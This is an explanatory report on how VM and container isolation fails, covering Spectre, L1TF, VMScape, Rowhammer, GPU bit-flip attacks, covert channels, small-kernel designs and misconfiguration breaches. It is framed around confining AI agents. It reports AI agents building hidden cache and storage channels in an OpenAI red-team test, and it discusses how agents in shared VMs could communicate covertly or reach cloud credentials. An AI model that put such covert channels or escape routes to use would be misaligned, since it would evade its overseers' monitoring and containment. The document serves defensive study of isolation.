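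Suppose a program keeps a list of ten items and checks that any requested position is between one and ten. After many valid requests, the processor predicts that the check will pass. When an attacker then asks for position 5,000, the processor reads whatever is at that location, which may be a secret, before the check finishes. If the program's next step uses that value to choose another piece of memory to load, the secret determines what ends up in the cache. The attacker can then recover the secret by timing reads, even though the check works as written and the program never returns the forbidden item.

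### Meltdown, Spectre and L1 Terminal Fault

Researchers published the first attacks of this kind, Meltdown and Spectre, in January 2018. A related flaw, L1 Terminal Fault (L1TF), became public that August.

Meltdown let an ordinary program read the kernel's memory. The affected processors, mostly Intel's, began working with data before they finished checking whether the program was allowed to read it. Code in one container could therefore use Meltdown to read data belonging to other containers on the same kernel. Meltdown didn't let a guest in a normal VM read the host, because the guest's page tables don't cover the host kernel's memory. Operating-system developers fixed Meltdown by removing most of the kernel's memory from the page tables that ordinary programs use.

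Spectre makes the victim's own code read the secret data, as in the list example. In another version, the attacker influences the branch predictor, the part of the processor that guesses where a program will jump next, so that the victim speculatively runs a piece of its own code that the attacker has picked. Spectre can cross boundaries such as those between two websites in one renderer, a program and the kernel, or a guest and its hypervisor. It was the main reason Google switched on site isolation so widely in 2018.

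L1TF is a more direct threat to VMs. *Rain*, by Hertogh, Quakkelaar and colleagues, explains that affected Intel processors skip the second translation of a guest's addresses if the guest has marked an entry in its own page table as invalid. The processor then speculatively treats the guest's address as a location in the host's memory. If the data there is in the L1 cache, the small cache inside each processor core, the guest can recover it. This could let a guest read data that the host or another VM had recently used on the same core.

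### VMScape

VMScape, a Spectre attack that researchers at ETH Zurich published in September 2025, lets a guest read the memory of its QEMU process on the host. Processor makers had already stopped guests from influencing branch predictions in the host's kernel. Guests could still influence predictions in ordinary host programs such as QEMU, according to the researchers' abstract in Semiconductor Engineering's *New Spectre Branch Target Injection, Spectre-BTI, Attack Primitives On CPUs (ETH Zurich)* (2025).

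Some earlier experiments on VMs were unrealistic because they assumed the attacker already had malware on the host, according to Kaspersky. VMScape needed only control of a guest VM and worked against unmodified QEMU in its default configuration. It read 32 bytes a second on an AMD Zen 4 processor and took 1,092 seconds (about 18 minutes) to find and extract a disk-encryption key, according to SecurityWeek's *VMScape*. The published result did not show an attacker reading another guest's data, which is normally in a different QEMU process.

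The fix clears the branch predictor each time control passes from the guest to QEMU. The researchers found that it slows common uses only slightly, though programs that rely heavily on simulated devices trigger it more often. Intel's *More Information on VMSCAPE* (2025) says that existing defences cover its processors and that Intel engineers worked with Linux developers to apply them to programs like QEMU.

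Clearing the predictor is only as reliable as the processor instruction that does it. Wikner (2024) found in *Cross-Process Spectre Exploitation* that this instruction left some predictions in place on two Intel core designs because of faulty microcode, the low-level code inside the processor. Wiebing and Giuffrida report in *Training Solo* that even when attacker and victim are perfectly separated, an attacker can sometimes get the victim's own activity to produce the misleading predictions.

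### L1TF Reloaded

Cloud companies responded to L1TF in 2018 by emptying the L1 cache before a guest ran and by adopting core scheduling. A processor core can often run two streams of instructions at once, which Intel calls hyperthreading, and core scheduling lets only VMs that trust each other share a core this way. Together these defences stopped one guest from directly reading another's data, but the hypervisor could still run on one half of a core while a hostile guest ran on the other. Linux developers doubted that anyone could exploit these brief overlaps in practice.

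Hertogh and colleagues demonstrated an attack in 2025 that they named L1TF Reloaded. The hypervisor, KVM, rarely loads another virtual machine's secrets on its own, so they had to make it do so. They used a "half-Spectre" pattern in KVM, which is code that checks a position in a list and reads the item but doesn't use the value in a way that reveals it. Such code is very common and harmless on its own. The researchers used it to bring any chosen part of the host's memory into the L1 cache, where they could read it through L1TF. Google had tried to remove these patterns from KVM in 2020, but the researchers found a usable one within a few hours of reading the code.

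They tested the attack on Google Cloud and Amazon Web Services (AWS) with both companies' permission. They rented whole machines so that no other customer's data was at risk, and both companies confirmed that their shared machines use the same hardware and software. On Google Cloud, 25 of 28 attempts stole the private key of a web server in another VM, which would let an attacker impersonate the website. The attempts took 14.2 hours on average, nearly all of it spent locating the key. All ten attempts made while other VMs kept the machine very busy also succeeded.

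| | VMScape | L1TF Reloaded |
|---|---|---|
| Affected processors | AMD Zen 1 to 5 and Intel Coffee Lake | Intel server processors up to Skylake |
| What the attacker needs | A guest under KVM and QEMU | Root in a guest on the victim's machine, with hyperthreading on |
| What the attacker can read | QEMU's memory | Any VM's memory on Google Cloud, only host data on AWS |
| Speed | 32 bytes a second on Zen 4 | About 1 byte a second |
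| Time to steal a key | About 18 minutes | 14.2 hours on average |

On AWS, the researchers could read the host's own records and see that other VMs existed, but they couldn't read those VMs' data. Amazon keeps guests' memory out of the hypervisor's page tables, so the hypervisor can't load it even speculatively. Google deployed a similar defence on its affected machines and paid the researchers more than $150,000. That was the most its cloud bounty programme had ever given, and more than half of kvmCTF's top reward for a full escape.

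Newer processors are not vulnerable to L1TF, but cloud companies keep old machines for years. Hertogh and colleagues estimated that 4 of AWS's 10 general-purpose Intel machine types and 4 of Google's 20 might run on vulnerable processors. They couldn't tell how many customers used those types.

### Rowhammer changes data instead of reading it

Memory chips store each bit as an electrical charge in a cell, and the cells sit in rows. The charge leaks away, so the chip refreshes every row many times a second. Opening a row also disturbs the rows beside it. If a program opens the same rows often enough between refreshes, it can flip bits in a neighbouring row, an effect called Rowhammer. Page tables don't prevent this, because the program uses only memory it has permission to use.

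The problem has grown as manufacturers have packed cells more tightly. *GPUHammer* (Lin, Qu and Saileshwar, 2025) cites laboratory tests in which flipping a bit took 139,000 openings of a row in DDR3, an older type of computer memory, but only 10,000 in its successor, DDR4.

In 2016 a team led by researchers at Vrije Universiteit Amsterdam used Rowhammer to attack one VM from another. Some hosts save space by keeping a single copy of memory pages that are identical in two VMs. The team's attack, Flip Feng Shui, used this feature to place a copy of the victim's data in memory cells vulnerable to Rowhammer, and then flipped a bit in it. The host normally makes a separate copy when a VM changes a shared page, but it doesn't detect a Rowhammer flip as a change. In one demonstration, the flip altered the public key that controlled who could log in to the victim's VM. The altered key was weak enough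 that the team could work out a matching private key and log in. Operators can prevent this attack by turning off page sharing, though this uses more memory.

Memory makers responded to Rowhammer with chips that detect when a program opens a row unusually often and refresh the neighbouring rows early. Attackers get past this defence by also opening many decoy rows, which overwhelm the chip's tracking. Error-correcting memory, common in servers, stores extra bits that let it repair a limited number of bit flips, as *Thunderhammer* (2025) explains.

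DDR5, the current generation of computer memory, combines early refreshes with error correction on the chip. Researchers from ETH Zurich and Google still flipped bits in all 15 DDR5 modules they tested in 2025, all made by SK Hynix. Their attack, Phoenix, gave an ordinary program root access in as little as 109 seconds, far less time than either of the VM leaks above took.

### From a graphics card to the host

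GPUHammer was the first Rowhammer attack on the memory of a separate graphics card. It produced only eight bit flips on an NVIDIA A6000, but one well-placed flip could cut the accuracy of image-recognition models by 56% to 80%.

In *GPUBreach*, the same group (Lin, Yan and colleagues, 2026) used bit flips to let an ordinary program alter the graphics card's page tables. The program can then read and change everything in the card's memory, including other users' cryptographic keys. It can also corrupt the card's driver, which runs with kernel rights, and become root on the host. The attack works even with an IOMMU, the hardware that limits which parts of the computer's memory a device can reach, because the driver trusts some of the data that the card can write.

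GPUBreach assumed that error correction was off, as it was by default on the cards that two cloud companies rented out. NVIDIA's main advice was to switch it on. *GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026) showed that error correction was not enough. Its attack opens the important rows far more often than the decoys, which produced 72,000 to 377,000 bit flips per gigabyte on four NVIDIA models. With that many flips, two or three sometimes fall close together, and error correction can repair only one.

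On an A6000 with error correction on, GPUThor caused about one uncorrectable error an hour. Each error crashes the card, but programs on it keep running for about 10 milliseconds first, which was long enough for an attacker to become root on a host without an IOMMU. The researchers also found one set of three bit flips that the card wrongly treated as repaired, so it didn't crash. They used these flips to become root even on a host with an IOMMU. Preparing the attack took about four days, and carrying it out took less than two minutes.

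GPUThor failed on the newer cards the researchers tried and on those with high-bandwidth memory, which many data-centre GPUs for AI use. In both studies, the cards were attached directly to the host or shared between containers. If a VM has a whole card to itself, the driver runs in the guest, so the same attack would presumably give root only in that guest. Giving containers access to an affected card is riskier, because a container's system-call filter can't control how a program uses the card's memory.

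### Programs that cooperate across a boundary

In a side-channel attack, the victim program leaks a secret unintentionally. Its developers can rewrite the code so that its timing no longer depends on the secret or, like Amazon, put the secret out of reach. In a covert channel, one program leaks deliberately by creating a pattern in something it shares with a second program, and the second program measures that pattern. The two programs can use a prearranged code, resend lost data, and switch to another shared resource if someone closes the first.

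At the NDSS security conference in 2017, researchers showed that programs in two separate VMs on Amazon's cloud could communicate using only the timing of the processor's cache. The channel carried more than 45 kilobytes a second without errors, even on a busy machine, which is more than a thousand times the speed of VMScape. It also supported SSH, a standard way to log in to a remote computer.

Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI's isolated red-team AI agents built a hidden CPU cache channel* (2026) reports that AI agents also set up such channels through shared storage and competition for processor time, as well as caches, when OpenAI asked them to in a 2026 test. To close every channel, an operator would have to stop programs from sharing hardware or make each program's timing independent of the others, which would waste much of the machine's capacity. Even the mathematical security proofs for seL4,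 a very small kernel, do not cover timing channels.

A covert channel is useful to an attacker only if the receiver can do something the sender can't, such as send data over the internet. The channel's speed limits how much data can get out. At 45 kilobytes a second, a password takes an instant, but a 100-gigabyte file takes about 26 days. A defender who can't close a channel can still reduce how much data gets out by adding noise or limiting how long the two programs share a machine.

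### No confirmed attacks, but little chance of seeing one

Hertogh and colleagues knew of no reports of realistic attacks that used the older processor flaws against real clouds. In 2021 the security researcher Julien Voisin did find working Spectre exploits outside a laboratory, on VirusTotal, a site where people upload suspicious files for checking. They appeared to come from a commercial tool for testing defences, so they weren't evidence of an attack.

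This lack of reports is weaker evidence than it would be for an ordinary escape. A hypervisor exploit may cause crashes or leave files behind, but a cache attack leaves almost no trace. Huntress, for example, could study the VMware toolkit because attackers had left it on a victim's systems. Hertogh and colleagues attacked Google's and Amazon's machines for several months without being detected by either company's monitoring, although Google had been watching for some types of L1TF attack since 2018.

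Attackers also have easier options. L1TF Reloaded requires an attacker to rent a VM on the same physical machine as the victim and then wait hours for a single key, while a conventional exploit gives control of the host in minutes. The slow attacks would be more attractive to a patient attacker with cheap computing time, especially one who only needs one key.

Defenders pay for protection whether or not anyone attacks. The cheapest defences are in wide use, but they tend to leave something exposed.

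| Defence | Cost | What it leaves exposed |
|---|---|---|
| Emptying the L1 cache and core scheduling | Low enough for Google and AWS to use both | Data that the hypervisor loads |
| Switching off hyperthreading | A significant loss of speed | Some host data, unless the operator also empties the L1 cache every time a guest starts |
| Switching off hardware translation of guests' addresses | So high that cloud companies avoid it | Nothing, as far as L1TF is concerned |
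| Keeping guests' memory out of the hypervisor's page tables | Low | The hypervisor's own data |
| Error correction on graphics cards | About 6% of memory and up to 10% of speed | Two or more flips close together |
| Refreshing DDR5 three times as often | About 8% of speed in the Phoenix tests | Attacks that need fewer openings of a row |

Of the defences against L1TF Reloaded, Amazon's gave the most protection for the effort. It didn't depend on finding every dangerous piece of code, and it protected customers against a combination of flaws that nobody had yet demonstrated on a real cloud.

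### What dedicated hardware removes

The L1TF Reloaded researchers, quoted in SC Media's *Public clouds threatened by old vulnerabilities*, said that cloud companies' business is to "provide remote code execution as a service". Customers who don't want to share a processor with strangers can rent a whole machine. This prevents other customers from reading their data through the processor or flipping bits in their memory. It also prevents hostile code in their own VMs from doing the same to other customers.

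However, code in a VM on a dedicated machine can still try to read the hypervisor's data, as the researchers did on AWS, and Rowhammer can give an ordinary program control of a machine even if it has only one user. The customer's own VMs also still share processors and memory. If a company runs 50 AI agents in 50 VMs on one dedicated machine, the agents can communicate through covert channels.

To prevent that, the company would need a separate machine for each agent, or for each group of agents allowed to communicate. Even then, machines that share storage or a network can affect each other's timing, so a slower channel may remain.

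## Do designs with a small attack surface hold better?

gVisor, Firecracker and seL4 give confined code fewer ways to attack trusted code than an ordinary container or a QEMU virtual machine does. Few of their published flaws come close to an escape, and the most serious recent ones were in features that are optional or that nobody had verified. However, a short list of flaws can also mean that few people have looked, and Firecracker depends on KVM, which had three escapes of its own in 2026.

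### What each design removes

When a program in a gVisor container makes a system call, an ordinary host program called the Sentry handles it in place of the host's kernel. The Sentry is itself a kernel, written in Go, a memory-safe language. Anjali, Caraza-Harter and Swift (2020) describe it as an additional layer of isolation between the application and the host's operating system. The Sentry needs the host for some tasks, such as reading from a disk, and a seccomp filter limits which system calls it can make. In 2019 gVisor's developers counted about 350 system calls in Linux. The Sentry offered 237 of them to programs in the container but could itself use at most 68 of the host's. An attacker would normally have to take over the Sentry and then find a host kernel flaw that one of those 68 calls can trigger.

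Amazon built Firecracker for services such as Lambda, which runs customers' short programs on demand. Lambda at first used containers to separate each customer's programs from one another and VMs to separate customers. Agache, Brooker and colleagues (2020) explain in *Firecracker* that containers forced a choice between security and compatibility. A typical Ubuntu Linux installation needs 224 different system calls to run without problems, so a strict filter on these calls breaks some software.

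Firecracker keeps KVM but replaces QEMU with a much smaller virtual machine monitor (VMM), the program that sets up a VM and simulates its devices. Its developers started from crosvm, Google's VMM for ChromeOS, and mainly deleted code, including support for USB and graphics. The 2020 version simulated little more than disks, network cards and a serial console. Firecracker is written in Rust and runs each VM in its own process.

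seL4 goes further and shrinks the kernel itself. It manages memory, runs programs and passes messages between them, while device drivers and file systems run outside it as ordinary programs. A program can use a piece of memory or contact another program only if it holds explicit permission. An operator who wants to run Linux on seL4 puts it in a VM, and a separate program outside the kernel simulates the devices.

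| Software | Lines of code | Interface |
|---|---|---|
| Linux kernel | Tens of millions | About 350 system calls offered to programs |
| QEMU | More than 1.4 million | Up to 270 different system calls to the host |
| KVM | About 120,000 | Part of the host kernel |
| gVisor | Hundreds of thousands | At most 68 system calls to the host |
| Firecracker | About 50,000 | 24 system calls to the host in 2020, 55 by 2026 |
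| seL4 | About 9,300 | Is the kernel itself |

Agache and colleagues report that Firecracker has 96% fewer lines of code than QEMU. But both need KVM, and including its code reduces the difference to about 89%. Firecracker and gVisor also both still run on the rest of the host's Linux kernel.

These designs may not use less of the host kernel. Anjali and her colleagues found that Firecracker and gVisor both executed substantially more host kernel code than the same programs running directly on Linux, which fits van Rijn and Rellermeyer's result for secure containers. Agache and colleagues partly answer this concern by citing research that found only 3% of kernel bugs in frequently used code, which in their experience is the code a VMM mostly uses. This is reassuring about a Firecracker process that works normally, but an attacker who has taken over the process can make any system call the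 filter permits, including rarely used ones.

### The published flaws

The table lists flaws from the CVE catalogue and, for seL4, from the project's release notes.

| Project | Flaw | What it allowed | Did it reach the host? |
|---|---|---|---|
| gVisor | CVE-2018-16359 | Renaming files on the host | Yes, but with no code execution reported |
| gVisor | CVE-2018-19333 | Overwriting the memory of root's programs | No, only inside the sandbox |
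| gVisor | CVE-2018-20168, CVE-2023-7258 | A crash | No |
| gVisor | CVE-2024-10026, CVE-2024-10603 | Predicting some network values from outside | No |
| gVisor | CVE-2025-2713 | Access to restricted files by an ordinary user | Not described as an escape |
| Firecracker | CVE-2019-18960 | Memory corruption through VSOCK, an optional device | Possibly, but nobody published an exploit |
| Firecracker | CVE-2020-16843 | Freezing a microVM's network | No |
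| Firecracker | CVE-2020-27174 | Using up the host's memory | Only as a denial of service |
| Firecracker | CVE-2026-5747 | Memory corruption through PCI, an optional feature | Possibly, under further conditions |
| seL4 | Multicore flaw, fixed in 2024 | A crash of the kernel | Only as a denial of service |
| seL4 | Cache flaw, fixed in 2024 | Reading old data from memory that seL4 had cleared | Possibly, as a data leak |

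None of these entries describes a demonstrated attack that ran code on the host. Both of Firecracker's memory-corruption flaws were in parts that an operator can leave out. The 2020 design had no PCI, the standard way to connect devices to a computer. Firecracker's developers added it later as an option, and AWS's *CVE-2026-5747* (2026) warns that operators who switch back to the older, simpler connection may get slower disks and networks.

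gVisor has made a similar trade. Originally a separate process called the Gofer opened files for the Sentry. In 2023 gVisor's developers let the Sentry open many of them directly, because going through the Gofer was slow, and relied on tighter rules about how it could do so. Neither project is therefore quite the design that its early papers describe, and customers who want speed will keep asking for more.

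### The flaw that Claude Mythos Preview found

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced that its language model Claude Mythos Preview had found a VMM flaw that lets a malicious guest corrupt memory on the host. Anthropic did not name the VMM, which was used in production and written in a memory-safe language. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng et al., 2026) explains how programs written in such languages can still corrupt memory. Rust, for instance, lets programmers mark code as "unsafe", which allows it to handle memory addresses directly. A VMM can't avoid such operations because it has to work with hardware.

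The model found an error in one of these operations that let a guest write outside its permitted area, into the memory of a process on the host. An attacker could easily use this error to crash the process, and perhaps as one step in an exploit chain. The model failed to build a working exploit. That is some evidence that the flaw is hard to exploit, because the same model wrote working exploits for the Linux kernel. But this was one model's attempt at one flaw, and a person or a later model might succeed.

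AWS published CVE-2026-5747 on the same day and thanked Anthropic for reporting it. A guest and a simulated device exchange data through a queue, and the guest specifies the queue's size when it sets up the device. Firecracker's PCI code let the guest change such settings after the device had started, so Firecracker could write outside the proper memory. The attacker needed root in the guest. Running code on the host, rather than just crashing Firecracker, also required other conditions, such as a custom guest kernel or particular snapshot settings. AWS says the bug did not affect any of its own services.

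GCVE (2026) gives the flaw a severity score of 7.5 and credits Anthropic with finding it. CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, had recorded no exploitation as of 8 April.

The unnamed VMM in the April announcement is probably Firecracker, which is in production, is written in Rust, and had a flaw (CVE-2026-5747) with the same effect. On 2 November Anthropic (2026) listed that flaw on its public dashboard of disclosed findings, but the list covers several Claude models and doesn't connect the entry with the announcement. In May the announcement still described the flaw as unpatched, although AWS had released fixed versions of Firecracker in April. This is slight evidence against the match, unless Anthropic had not updated the text. Other VMMs written in Rust share code with Firecracker, so the unnamed VMM could be one of them.

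Anthropic can settle the question by releasing the document that describes the flaw. In April it published a hash of the document, a short fingerprint calculated from its contents, and promised to release the document within 135 days of reporting the flaw to the software's developers. Anyone could then check that the document matches the hash. The dashboard also has hashes, but Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) specifies a different format from the one in the April post, so comparing them doesn't help.

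### What Firecracker inherits from KVM and Linux

Firecracker relies on the host's Linux kernel to allocate processor time and memory and to read and write disks. Agache and colleagues chose this partly because good schedulers can take decades to get right, and they acknowledge that the choice increases the code an operator has to trust.

In 2023, Jietao Xiao and colleagues attacked containers running in microVMs, using Firecracker and a similar system called Kata Containers, by getting the microVM to pass ordinary requests on to the host in harmful ways. Their attacks slowed neighbouring containers and could crash the host, and they identified a potential way to gain privileges. These attacks use the VMM as designed, so rewriting it in Rust does not help against them.

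Firecracker's list of flaws also leaves out flaws in KVM. Two of the three KVM escapes from 2026, Januscape and Zapscape, worked only where the guest could run VMs of its own, which is called nested virtualisation. Typical Lambda programs do not need this, and operators could block both escapes by hiding the processor's virtualisation features from the guest. But recent versions of Linux turn nested virtualisation on by default for Intel and AMD hosts, so operators need to check the setting even with a small VMM.

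A company that runs Firecracker inside an ordinary rented cloud VM also relies on nested virtualisation, which the cloud provider must allow. Code in one of the company's microVMs would have to take over the rented VM before it could use Januscape or Zapscape against the provider's machine.

ITScape, the third KVM flaw, is harder to dismiss because it affected the simulation of interrupts on arm64 machines, where Firecracker uses KVM's simulated interrupt controller. Operators of arm64 hosts should assume that guests could reach the flaw before the fix was installed, unless they know that their microVMs never used the faulty part of the controller.

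### What seL4's proofs cover

Testing can try only some of the inputs that a program might receive. In 2009 Gerwin Klein and colleagues published a proof that covers all of them for the seL4 kernel, which then had 8,700 lines of C and 600 of assembly language. They wrote a precise specification of what the kernel should do and proved that the C code never does anything else. A program called Isabelle checked every step. Among other errors, the proof rules out writes past the end of a buffer and the use of memory after the kernel has freed it. Proving the code correct also exposed 144 errors in it that testing had missed.

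Later proofs show that, on some processors, the compiled machine code matches the C, so a compiler error can't undermine the original proof. They also show that a program without permission can't change data, and can learn it only through timing.

All of this holds under certain assumptions:

- The processor and memory behave as their makers document. Rowhammer violates this assumption.
- The kernel's start-up code, its hand-written assembly language and its handling of the processor's caches are correct.
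- Devices that can write directly to memory are switched off, trusted or restricted by other hardware.
- The system's designer has given each program the right permissions.

The proofs also apply only to particular processors and settings. They don't cover a kernel running on several processor cores at once, or the separate program that simulates devices for a Linux VM.

Neither of the seL4 flaws from 2024 was in anything the proofs covered. The crash affected an unverified multicore configuration for running VMs. The other flaw was in cache handling, which the proofs assume is correct. seL4 cleared a piece of memory before reusing it, but on some Arm machines the old contents could remain readable. An attacker who wants to escape from seL4 would do best to look for other errors in unverified configurations or in what the proofs assume.

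The main drawback is the labour required. Klein's team spent about 20 person-years on the first proof, including developing the tools for it, and about two designing and writing the kernel. The same methods are not feasible for Linux, which is thousands of times larger and changes every day.

### The HACMS attacks on a helicopter

DARPA, the US military's research agency, had professional testers attack seL4 in its High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS) programme, which ran from 2012 to 2017. The test vehicles included a small quadcopter and Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a full-sized helicopter that can fly without a pilot. The testers easily took control of the vehicles' original software. Developers then rebuilt the most important parts, using seL4 to keep them separate.

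The developers left the helicopter's camera software on Linux but put it in a VM on top of seL4. They gave the testers control of that VM and six weeks to break out, but the testers could not leave it or disturb the rest of the helicopter's systems. In February 2017 the helicopter flew while under attack from rogue camera software and a virus on a USB stick. The attack took over some less important systems, but the helicopter kept flying safely.

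The HACMS exercise is useful because the testers started inside the boundary, as a hostile AI agent would. They also had a fixed six weeks, so their failure is stronger evidence of security than an absence of reported flaws. But six weeks is short compared with the VMware case, where attackers probably had their exploit for a year or more before the flaws it used became public. The helicopter also ran a small, fixed set of programs, while a cloud server has to keep accepting new customers and software.

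In 2021 DARPA took a HACMS quadcopter to the DEF CON hacking conference and invited the public to attack it. Nobody succeeded, though a few days of attempts at a conference add little evidence beyond the six-week test.

### Protected KVM and Amazon's proofs

Android's protected KVM, or pKVM, applies part of this approach to phones. On an ordinary KVM host, whoever controls the kernel can read every VM's memory. pKVM moves a small part of KVM to a processor mode with more privileges than Android's Linux kernel, where it controls which memory the kernel and each VM can reach. An attacker who exploits a flaw in the rest of the kernel should therefore still not be able to read a protected VM's memory, and a guest that takes over its VMM controls only an ordinary process on the phone.

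In 2025 pKVM received a certificate at SESIP Level 5, the highest level of an international scheme for evaluating device security. The certificate required an independent laboratory to test pKVM against highly skilled attackers. In the same year, Kayvan Memarian and colleagues at the University of Cambridge reported finding several critical bugs in pKVM by writing a precise description of its correct behaviour and comparing the running software with it. So even a small hypervisor from a well-funded team contained serious errors until somebody checked it this way.

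Amazon has applied proofs to individual parts of its systems. In 2023 Firecracker's developers described using Kani, a tool that proves properties of Rust code, on the parts that handle device queues and limit each guest's share of the disk and network. Kani found several bugs. The 2026 PCI flaw also concerned device queues, but the developers added the faulty code later, so the earlier proofs did not cover it.

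In December 2025 Amazon announced the Nitro Isolation Engine, a small component written in Rust that controls the hypervisor's access to customers' memory on servers that use its Graviton5 processor. Amazon says it has proved mathematically that this component keeps VMs isolated. This design limits the damage from errors in the rest of the hypervisor, much as Amazon's earlier decision to keep guests' memory out of the hypervisor's page tables limited L1TF Reloaded. Any such proof assumes that the processor works correctly.

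### Few flaws, or few people looking?

Firecracker has a twenty-eighth as many lines of code as QEMU. If both had the same number of flaws per line, Firecracker would have about one flaw for every 28 in QEMU. Part of the difference in their records therefore comes from size alone. Having fewer flaws helps the operator, but it doesn't show that Firecracker's code is unusually good.

Amazon uses Firecracker and Google uses gVisor to run programs from the public. Anyone can cheaply rent a place inside one, and an escape could expose other customers. Amazon's Lambda service, which runs on Firecracker, was handling trillions of requests a month by 2020. A lack of interest from attackers therefore doesn't convincingly explain the record of either system, though an attacker who found an escape would have a strong reason to keep it secret. seL4 has received much less attention from attackers, but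 the evidence for its security is mainly its proofs, whose strength doesn't depend on how many people have attacked it.

Anthropic's dashboard might eventually allow a fairer comparison, because one group is searching many projects with similar tools. By November it had reported 5,087 flaws in 680 open-source projects. The published details include the flaw in Firecracker, one in runc and two in Linux, but none in gVisor or seL4. This is weak evidence so far because Anthropic names a project only when its disclosure period ends, most of the flaws are still secret, and the dashboard doesn't show how much effort went into each project.

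A better test is to take flaws from widely studied software and ask whether a different design would have stopped them. In 2020 researchers found that a flaw in how Linux handles raw network packets, CVE-2020-14386, could let code escape a container. gVisor's developers pointed out that the Sentry handles these packets itself, so a program in gVisor could not reach the faulty code.

Simon Biggs, Damon Lee and Gernot Heiser applied the same test to 115 critical Linux flaws in 2018. They judged that a system built on a verified microkernel such as seL4 would have eliminated 40% of them and made nearly all the others less severe. Heiser helped create seL4, and the three researchers had to imagine how the alternative system would work. But the result doesn't depend on how many people have attacked seL4, because the flaws all come from Linux.

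Both comparisons support the view that a smaller attack surface blocks attacks that would otherwise work. They don't count new errors in the Sentry or in the programs that replace Linux's drivers. If few such errors are known, the reason may well be that few people have looked for them. Even in KVM, which is far more widely used than gVisor or seL4, Januscape went unnoticed for about 16 years.

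## How often does isolation fail through misconfiguration and not a new exploit?

A misconfiguration is a setting that gives confined code access that the operator did not intend. Attackers have used such settings and stolen administrator passwords to take over thousands of container hosts and encrypt entire companies' VMs without a new exploit. Misconfiguration may well be the most common way isolation fails, but nobody has published a count that would prove it, and the percentages people usually quote measure something else.

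### Settings that give the host away

Most of these errors start as a feature that some legitimate program needs.

| Error | Why operators do it | Why the boundary no longer protects anything |
|---|---|---|
| Privileged container | Software that manages disks or networks needs broad rights | Docker drops its default filters and gives root in the container all of root's powers and the host's devices, including its disks |
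| Exposed control interface | Tools need to start containers remotely or from inside another container | Anyone who can send it commands can ask for a new container with access to the whole host |
| Shared host folder | The code has to work on the user's files | The code can change anything in the folder, including files that programs on the host later run |
| Reachable cloud credentials | Programs need them to use storage and databases | The code can fetch the data over the network without leaving its VM |
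| Open outbound network | The code has to download packages | The code can send out whatever it can read, and attack other machines |

In all these cases, the kernel and the hypervisor enforce exactly what the operator configured, so installing updates or reducing the attack surface doesn't help. For example, Firecracker can't protect a password that the operator has copied into the microVM.

### Mass campaigns against Docker and Kubernetes

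Docker's control interface runs as root on the host. By default only local programs can reach it, but if an operator opens it to the network without requiring a certificate, anyone who finds it can use it. Criminals scan the whole internet for such machines, mostly to mine cryptocurrency on them.

In October 2019 Unit 42 described Graboid, a worm (a program that spreads by itself) that had reached more than 2,000 unsecured Docker hosts. In April 2020 Aqua Security reported thousands of attempts almost every day in a campaign that installed a program called Kinsing. In July 2020 the security company Intezer described the Doki campaign, in which attackers used Docker to create a container with access to the host's entire file system. They could then take over the host by changing its files.

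Kubernetes has similar interfaces, and they control many machines at once. Trend Micro counted nearly 50,000 IP addresses that a group called TeamTNT compromised between March and May 2021, some of them more than once. In a three-month search in 2023, Aqua Security found exposed Kubernetes clusters at more than 350 organisations, and at least 60% of the clusters already contained an attacker's software. That figure suggests that criminals find open clusters quickly, but it doesn't measure how common open clusters are, because Aqua counted only those it could get into.

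In May 2022 the Shadowserver Foundation, a non-profit organisation that scans the internet for insecure machines, found more than 380,000 Kubernetes servers that answered its requests, about 84% of those it could see. Shadowserver said the owners probably hadn't meant to expose these servers, but cautioned that an answer didn't mean an attacker could control them. Many reports still called them "open".

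### Capital One

In March 2019 Paige Thompson, a former Amazon Web Services engineer, copied Capital One's data on about 100 million people in the United States and 6 million in Canada. The bank kept the data in Amazon's cloud, where it also ran a web application firewall, a program that inspects requests to a website before passing them on.

The firewall's configuration let an outsider send requests through it to other addresses, including Amazon's metadata service, an internal service that issues temporary credentials to VMs in Amazon's cloud. According to the US prosecutors' complaint, the firewall's credentials could list and read more than 700 folders of data. A firewall has no obvious need for such access, and without that access the forwarded request would have gained Thompson little.

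The Capital One breach involved neither a VM escape nor a hypervisor failure. The bank learned of the theft in July, when a stranger emailed to say that some of its data appeared to be on GitHub. It later paid an $80 million penalty to a US regulator and $190 million to settle a lawsuit by customers.

Amazon responded in November 2019 with a version of the metadata service that requires the caller to obtain a token first, which stops most requests of the kind Thompson sent. It offers much less protection against code that already runs inside the VM, such as an AI agent with a command line, because that code can request the token and then the credentials as any legitimate program there would. The operator has to block that code's access to the service or ensure that the credentials grant little access.

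### Ransomware that starts on the hypervisor

Ransomware groups encrypt a victim's files and demand payment for the key. A company that runs its servers as VMs on the ESXi hypervisor is an efficient target for them, because each VM's disk is a file on the host. Someone with administrator rights on the hypervisor can encrypt hundreds of servers without logging in to any of them.

In July 2025, Google Threat Intelligence Group described an attack method that doesn't rely on a software flaw. A group it calls UNC3944 phones a company's help desk, poses as an employee and asks for a new password. The attackers search internal documents for the names of VMware administrators, then call again posing as one of them. With the administrator's account, they reach vCenter, the server that manages the company's ESXi machines, and from there they take control of the hypervisors. They delete the backups,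 shut down the VMs and encrypt the disks.

In September 2023 the ransomware group ALPHV claimed to have encrypted more than 100 ESXi hypervisors at the casino company MGM Resorts. MGM estimated that the attack cost it about $100 million.

The boundary between guest and host held in these attacks, but it didn't protect the guests because the attackers came from the host's side. Hypervisors protect the host from its guests, but whoever administers the host can still control the guests. If one account controls every hypervisor in a company, its password is as useful to an attacker as a VM escape.

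Some outside attacks on ESXi don't depend on stolen passwords. In the ESXiArgs campaign of February 2023, which US agencies said had hit more than 3,800 servers, the attackers probably exploited a flaw that VMware had fixed two years before. In another case, ESXi machines connected to a company's Windows network gave full control to any member of a group named "ESX Admins", even though no such group existed until someone created it. Microsoft reported in July 2024 that several ransomware groups had exploited this. The case is hard to classify because the default setting worked as designed, yet it received a CVE number and a fix.

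### Where the percentages come from

The best-known figure comes from the research firm Gartner, which predicted in 2019 that 99% of cloud security failures up to 2025 would be the customer's fault. An earlier version of the prediction put the figure at 95% up to 2020. Neither is a measurement, and "the customer's fault" would include a weak password or an update that nobody installed.

In Red Hat's 2022 survey of about 300 Kubernetes users, 53% said they had detected a misconfiguration in the past year, and 38% said they had found a major vulnerability. The 53% can include teams that corrected a wrong setting before any breach, so the survey doesn't show how attackers get in.

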